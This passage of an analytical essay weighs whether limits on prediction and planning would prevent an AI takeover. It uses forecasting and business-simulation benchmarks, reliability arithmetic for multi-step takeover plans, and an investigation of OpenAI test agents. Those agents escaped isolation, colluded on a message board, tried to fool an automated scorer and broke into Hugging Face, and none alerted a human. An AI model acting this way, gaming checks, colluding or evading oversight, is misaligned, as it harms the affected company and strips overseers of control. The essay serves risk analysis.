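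Barak and Edelman use cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence about people. Swedish men score about 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
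| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that quick processing of information isn't the key to leadership, because if it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores, and they clearly don't. Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, even though the executives earn three times as much.

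But chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, and larger companies presumably need longer and more complicated plans. The heads of the largest companies score about the same as lawyers. Medicine and law also select people by examination, so high scores in those jobs partly result from that selection.

Leaders may need several talents at once, which would lower their average on any one of them. If a job requires someone in the top tenth for intelligence, energy and charm, and these are independent, only one person in 1,000 qualifies, even though one in ten is intelligent enough. The data cover only the human range, so a small benefit from moving from 5.8 to 6.7 is weak evidence about a system that reads every document in a company and works without sleep.

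Barak later joined OpenAI, where he has worked on safety. In his January 2025 essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he still argued that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, but also that AI safety would not be solved on its own.

### Can a plan work without long predictions?

A planner who can correct errors doesn't have to predict far ahead. Suppose a ship's position error starts at 1 km and doubles every day. After ten days without correction, the ship is 1,024 km off course. If the captain measures its position to within 1 km each day and steers back on course, the ship is never more than about 2 km off. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system on a chosen path, because the system magnifies small pushes just as it magnifies small errors.

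This is a strong reply to Barak and Edelman, since successful executives and generals work this way, as does a planner that replans after every observation. It requires an AI that can frequently observe what is happening and respond. A system that people have put in charge of a business can do that, but one in hiding risks being discovered each time it checks on people or changes course, so it has to rely more on prediction.

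Another objection, from a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage. Barak and Edelman argue that most long-term strategies aren't worth much, but the reader said they would have to show that none gives such an advantage. An AI could also wait for an opening without predicting when it will come. If a usable opening has a 2% chance of appearing each month, the chance of at least one in five years is about 70%. But the AI has to recognize the opening and use it before anyone closes it, and people with AI tools will be looking for the same weaknesses.

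A second reader objected that scientists pursue long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Other mathematicians could check each result along the way. If long projects generally break into short, checkable tasks, an AI trained on short tasks can carry out long projects.

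That would also help people, because they could direct short-term AIs through the same series of tasks. The question is then whether the people in charge add anything. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer helped. Politics lacks the fixed rules and quick results of chess, so people may stay useful there for longer. Still, the example suggests that any advantage held by humans aided by AI could be temporary.

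### What weather models have gained

Learned weather models test how close forecasters were to the limit of prediction. They learn how the atmosphere usually develops from decades of past weather, while conventional models calculate its development from the laws of physics. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's model forecasts cyclones three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, which can give an extra day of warning.

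Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic and Pacific storms better than any other public model and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how, when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

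So the best earlier forecasts were much less accurate than the available measurements allowed, even though meteorologists had worked on them for decades. People may be just as far from the limit of what they could predict in politics or business. But the gain was one day at a range of three days, which is no evidence that a better model could forecast a particular storm months ahead.

Vonich and Hakim looked for a much larger gain using GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the model's forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and a smaller set of forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. The obstacle was that the method requires data on the future weather, not that it takes too much computation, since each adjustment in the smaller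 set took about four hours on a single graphics processor. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

Part of the improvement also came from cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different learned model, its errors fell by at most 21%, around four days into the forecast. Learned models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a problem that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) also discusses. Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator), which is too coarse to show the small storms where much of that growth begins. Their experiment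 therefore weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit but doesn't disprove the limit.

A takeover would have no precedent, and weather forecasting offers some evidence of how well learned models predict unprecedented events. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that a conventional physics model still beat leading AI weather models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

### Forecasting contests

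Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional human forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Each team estimates the probabilities of future events, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to what happened. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20.03 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61% chance and a 50% chance.

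*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. A lead of 0.26 is like the difference between 50.1% and 50%, and could easily be chance. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the previous season.

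De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that he now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, though he did not think so a year earlier. He has worked with an AI forecasting company, but contest results support his view. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

AI systems have also caught up on ForecastBench, a test that includes questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically level with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

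Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute. The paper also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices, since the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it.

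If the world is too uncertain for anyone to predict much better than this, people, bots and markets should all get similar scores, as they do here. But we would also see similar scores if AI systems were passing the human level as they improved, or if they copied human forecasts.

The Metaculus results don't yet distinguish between these explanations. The bots' improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, but the contests may be too small to show whether the bots have plateaued. In the spring contest, Metaculus could compare the human and AI teams on only 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. Narrowing that interval to one point either side of the estimate would take about 1,300 questions.

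The questions also cover only short periods. Those in the spring contest concerned events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The results show that AI systems can forecast as well as skilled people over a few months, which is enough to help with many steps of a takeover. They don't test Barak and Edelman's claim about plans that last for years.

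### Running a business for a year

Simulated businesses test that claim more directly, because an agent's early decisions affect what happens to it later. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Some made money in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop. These failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so that doesn't seem to explain them.

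Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench in which suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business. Models start with $500 and run a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Measured by model release date, the record has risen at a nearly steady rate of about $822 a month, so current models haven't reached a ceiling on this test.

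*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a more complicated test, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what competitors plan, and many decisions take weeks to show results. Even counting only each model's best run, just Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the $1 million they started with. All of the models did worse than a program that followed fixed rules.

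This fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that simple rules catch up with sophisticated reasoning over long horizons. But if unpredictability alone were the cause, the models should have done about as well as the rules, since they could have followed similar ones. They did worse and often went bankrupt, which suggests that they were making avoidable mistakes.

In a later test, *CEO Arena* (2026), three of eight language models beat a fixed set of rules at running companies that competed over 500 days. The rules never went bankrupt, and they were a tougher opponent than a rule of thumb because the researchers had chosen them by trying out policies in 75 other simulated worlds. The two tests differ too much to measure progress between them, but the later result is evidence that language models' performance isn't capped at the level of well-tuned rules.

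Models have done worse with real businesses so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five companies, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each company had $1,000 and that the agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per company, although it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's companies made a total of 11 sales but lost about $200 each. Most human founders wouldn't make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so these losses are weak evidence about long-term planning. They do show that earning money in the real world, an early step in many takeover stories, is harder for these models than the vending-machine results suggest.

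Long games mostly test persistence. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps. Players can try again after losing a battle, so finishing the game takes little foresight.

The best agents in CEO-Bench both predicted outcomes and corrected their plans. They wrote programs to forecast when customers would leave and how much cash the company would have in different scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that agents did better if they were good at forecasting delayed consequences and adapting to competitors. Claude Fable 5 continued to adjust its strategy late into the run and kept a small customer base throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted more customers, then became passive and lost them all midway through.

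## How much better than humans an AI would have to reason

An AI attempting a takeover would have to beat people, who are not ideal reasoners. People misread evidence, lose track of long plans and fail to notice what their rivals are doing. Many are also bad at running a company, as were the models that went bankrupt in CEO-Bench.

Aaronson makes this point in the reply discussed earlier, where he says that robots would need only better heuristics than ours. In the same passage of his survey of the P versus NP problem, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he points out that P ≠ NP would limit every ordinary computer and plausibly every human brain too, so we can't infer from it which of them would win. When a reader asked how people manage to do mathematics at all if it is so hard to compute, Aaronson answered in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* that human mathematics is "an extremely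 hit-or-miss business" that relies on inherited heuristics.

The standard in this reply is right for most scenarios, but it leaves open how large the AI's advantage has to be. A slightly better reasoner might win every time or almost never, depending on the contest.

### Efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky often uses a very strong version of "smarter than us", which he calls efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped create, says that an agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error, in its beliefs or its plans, that you could systematically predict. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Its plans would also serve its goals at least as well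 as any you could think of.

Share prices are the closest everyday example of efficient beliefs. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way a large company's shares will move over the next month. A modern chess program playing an ordinary person is an example of efficient planning. If the program makes a move that looks foolish, the person should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Companies aren't efficient in this way, because outsiders often see an obvious mistake years before the company corrects it.

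Efficiency is measured relative to people, so an efficient agent can fail at any problem that people also fail at, and the hardness theorems don't rule out such an agent. But the standard is still demanding. KataGo played Go better than any human and didn't meet it, because once people knew about the ring trick, they could predict its mistakes.

A system can be better than people at finding its own errors on average and still miss one that a person notices. So the conclusion doesn't follow when one commenter on the Arbital article argues that every superintelligence must be efficient because it would predict its own errors better than people could and would correct any it knew about.

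Another commenter objects that few arguments about dangerous AI depend on efficiency, since a system can be dangerous without being better than people in every way. A reply in the same discussion concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption". It is more useful as a warning to people who expect an AI to fall for an obvious trap. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says "what flaws you see yourself, it may also see". That is a good reason not to rely on simple traps, but it doesn't show that the AI would avoid every trap.

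### Winning a match or completing a chain

In the earlier chess example, a 94% chance of winning each game against Carlsen gave Komodo a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match, because it needs to win only three of the games:

$$0.94^5 + 5\,(0.94^4)(0.06) + 10\,(0.94^3)(0.06^2) \approx 0.998$$

Longer matches magnify even a small advantage. A player who wins 55% of games wins a five-game match 59% of the time, a 101-game match 84% of the time and a 1,001-game match 99.9% of the time.

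Suppose a takeover plan has 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step is 99% reliable, the plan works $0.99^{50}$ = 61% of the time. At 95%, it works 8% of the time. Similarly, Komodo would win 50 games in a row against Carlsen less than 5% of the time.

The results differ because Komodo can lose two games and still win the match, while one failure ruins the 50-step plan. Most real plans fall between the two. Where they fall depends on whether the AI can retry a failed step or use another route, and whether a failure leads people to stop it.

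The table shows the chance of completing all 50 steps if the AI can keep retrying each one until it succeeds or someone stops it for good. Each figure is the result of the earlier formula for repeated attempts, raised to the 50th power.

| Success rate per attempt | 1% of failures end the plan | 10% end it | 50% end it | Every failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
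| 95% | 97% | 77% | 27% | 8% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.9% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If people stop an AI after only 1% of its failures, it can fail half the time and still be as likely to succeed as an AI that is 99% reliable but is stopped the first time it fails. An AI that reasons very poorly can therefore succeed if its overseers are careless, while careful overseers can defeat one that is right 95% of the time.

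Alternative routes also help, especially if the AI has one for each step. Suppose each step has two independent routes, each of which works 95% of the time, and trying the wrong one does no harm. The step then works 99.75% of the time, and the whole plan works 88% of the time. A complete second plan would raise the chance of success only from 8% to 15%, and reaching 88% would take about 27 complete plans.

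An AI could fail many times at earning money or finding computers to rent and still succeed. Hiding from an alert developer, or releasing a weapon that it couldn't test, is much more like a 50-step chain in which every step must work. Better-than-human reasoning may be enough for a plan made mostly of tasks that allow failures, but each additional step that allows none raises the reliability the AI needs.

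### Copies, speed and access

An AI may also be able to make up for limited reasoning by running many copies of itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that a country needs millions of children and more than 15 years of training to produce a world champion at Go. But anyone with the hardware can copy a program like AlphaZero.

Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies assumed a training run of $10^{30}$ operations, which is far more than developers have used so far. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$. If we keep Karnofsky's assumption that one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second, that pays for

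$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{14}} = 5 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 160{,}000 \text{ years}$$

of running time. The developer could run 160,000 copies for a year, which is about as many people as work at Google but far fewer than serve in the US armed forces. At GPT-6.2 Astra's hourly rate, they would cost about $15 billion. The largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger, and if training compute quadrupled every year, it would take about five and a half years to grow from the Grok 4 figure to Karnofsky's. His scenario therefore needs more computing power than a 2025 training run provides, but not impossibly more.

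Copies of an AI can try many approaches at once and check one another's work. If 101 copies each answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote won't reveal an error they all share, however many copies take part.

Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for deliveries and test results, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Speed helps most in work done entirely on computers, or when the AI has to respond to people before they can respond to it.

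Access can help even more, since an AI that already has power needs less planning to get things done. Dictators of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled an army and a police force.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses simulations to compare intelligence with knowledge and access. An agent picks an idea, tests it, and keeps it if it helps. It has up to 100 discoveries to make, some of which it can test only after making others. Most simulations also include useless ideas, up to nine for each possible discovery.

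Intelligence in this model is the probability $\beta$ that the agent picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. Every test takes the same amount of time, however intelligent the agent is. If a share $r$ of the available ideas is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If one idea in ten is useful, their chances of finding a useful one are 0.19 and 0.91, so the superintelligent agent finds useful ideas 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but can't exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

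In the simulations, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. Its advantage was smallest when both agents started with 70% of the knowledge and there were no useless ideas to avoid. When each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might, even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of about 9.

Luuk also made ten of the discoveries require authorization, which took extra time. In the simulation of digital work, this cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. The advantage shrinks because both agents have to wait for approval. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another needs 90, the first is nine times as fast. If both also wait 40 days, they need 50 and 130 days, and the first is only 2.6 times as fast.

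Luuk concludes that governments and developers should concentrate on restricting what AI systems know and can do, not how intelligent they are. The simulations support restricting access, but the benefits of intelligence are limited in them largely because of how the model defines intelligence. A more intelligent agent in the simulation can only choose better from a fixed list of ideas. It can't think of a new idea, design one experiment that tests several ideas, or work out an answer without a test. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between agents and knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

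Competition matters a great deal in a takeover. If an AI and its overseers are racing to find the same flaw in a security system, being 2.8 times as fast could decide who wins. The simulation's approval delays work because no agent can get around them, but an AI in a takeover scenario might forge the approval or persuade someone to give it. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital systems, where an AI can test ideas and use stolen access almost at once. He recommends requiring physical keys or the approval of several people for the most important actions.

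### What defenders have

People start with nearly all the power. They own the power stations, chip factories and weapons, and they can switch off a computer without explaining what is wrong with it. They can also survive many defeats, while an AI that needs secrecy might lose everything through one mistake. A company that loses control of its network for a week has a serious problem, but humanity remains in control.

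Inside a single network, the defenders are the ones who have to succeed every time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If defenders stop each attack with 99% probability, they have only a 61% chance of stopping 50 independent attacks. Good security therefore also limits the damage after a break-in, so that one failure by the defenders doesn't decide the outcome either.

AI systems also depend on human workers, who supply their chips with electricity, cooling and replacement parts. An AI that suddenly killed most people might lose its electricity within days or weeks. To avoid this, it would first need robots that could keep the grid running, or people willing to keep working for it.

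A few surviving copies of the AI could perhaps run on solar panels and slowly rebuild industry with robots, since nobody would be left to interfere. But those robots would have to repair themselves and build more robots from salvaged parts, which nobody has demonstrated. The need for power and parts is therefore a strong objection to an early, sudden strike, but a much weaker one to a takeover by AI systems that already run most factories and power stations.

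Defenders can also use AI, so a hostile AI would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, as Barak and Edelman argued. A company could use the models that broke into the AI Security Institute's test network to find flaws in its own network. But it has to do this before an attack, with tools it can trust. A large break-in in July 2026 tested both conditions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

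That month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed public record of AI agents working together against the rules. According to the report, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve this way.

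OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents mainly wanted to pass their test. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the secret string for any task, so they had little reason to steal answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI program classified these reasons, and the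 investigators didn't have time to check its work closely.

The agents could have submitted the string on the first night and passed, because OpenAI wasn't using the check they feared. All their work to fool the scorer, including the attack, came from a false belief they shared and never corrected. Having 1,200 agents made no difference, because they had all reached the same conclusion from a published paper about the test.

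Wijk and colleagues describe other poor reasoning. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Some hoped its computers also ran their tests, though the investigators couldn't tell whether they had good reason to think so. One agent saw two waves of system resets, predicted when the next would come, and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no reset came then. Another asked whether anyone objected to a risky step and went ahead after about 40 seconds. Several agents crashed their own runs with experiments, and seven stopped within five minutes, apparently because of the same experiment.

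But some of their decisions were sensible. One agent was planning to tamper with the scoring process, but dropped the plan after estimating that its existing answer had a more than 90% chance of being right and that tampering had a more than 10% chance of making it fail. This was a rough expected-utility calculation of the kind a careful person might make.

The agents achieved so much despite their mistakes because an agent that found a way forward told hundreds of others, while a failed experiment usually set back only the agent that ran it. Agents near the end of their allotted computing budgets volunteered for the riskiest experiments. One coordinating agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nobody stopped the agents for several days, even though OpenAI had already investigated an outage caused by earlier agents. OpenAI had responded to that outage by replacing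 the affected system on 6 July, which erased a previous message board, but agents in the new tests were communicating again by 8 July.

The incident also provides evidence about a weak point in Karnofsky's scenario, the assumption that huge numbers of copies would work together without any of them giving the others away. The investigators searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. No agent did, although many recognized that the attack was outside their task. This makes Karnofsky's assumption more plausible. But the agents had no obvious way to report the problem, and developers could provide one and train models to use it.

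The investigation shows how much defenders can gain from AI. OpenAI eventually let the investigators use up to 400 million tokens of model input and output a minute. A person reads about 250 words a minute, so that is roughly the reading speed of a million people. Without the models, three people could not have studied so many long records in six days.

But the tools made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and found that it often accepted the attackers' version of events uncritically. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. Defenders who use the same model as the attacker may therefore overlook the same things, and the model may even be helping the attacker.

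The incident was still far from a takeover. The agents were pursuing a passing score, not lasting control, and they rarely tried to hide anything from people. Around 7% of the records contained disguised commands, but these were small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer. Many agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model.

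Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, is more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers, to a full takeover. In August she expected that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a lasting secret operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work, while governments came to depend on its systems. One reader replied that most ways of seizing power, such as a sudden robot coup, wouldn't be available that soon. Another pointed out that her six-month forecast covered only the first step.

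Cotra's percentage is a subjective estimate that depends on how hard the remaining steps are. The agents organized themselves and broke into a real company, but they didn't show that they could stay hidden while people searched for them, survive a shutdown or gain control of power stations and weapons. Failures at those steps are much more likely to end the plan. In the table above, an AI that succeeds in half its attempts has a 61% chance of finishing if each failure has a 1% chance of leading people to stop it, but less than a 1% chance of finishing if each failure has a 10% chance.

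Cotra replies that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. They put their effort into deceiving an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on human investigators. If she is right, the same agents with a different goal would have been harder to catch, even without better reasoning.
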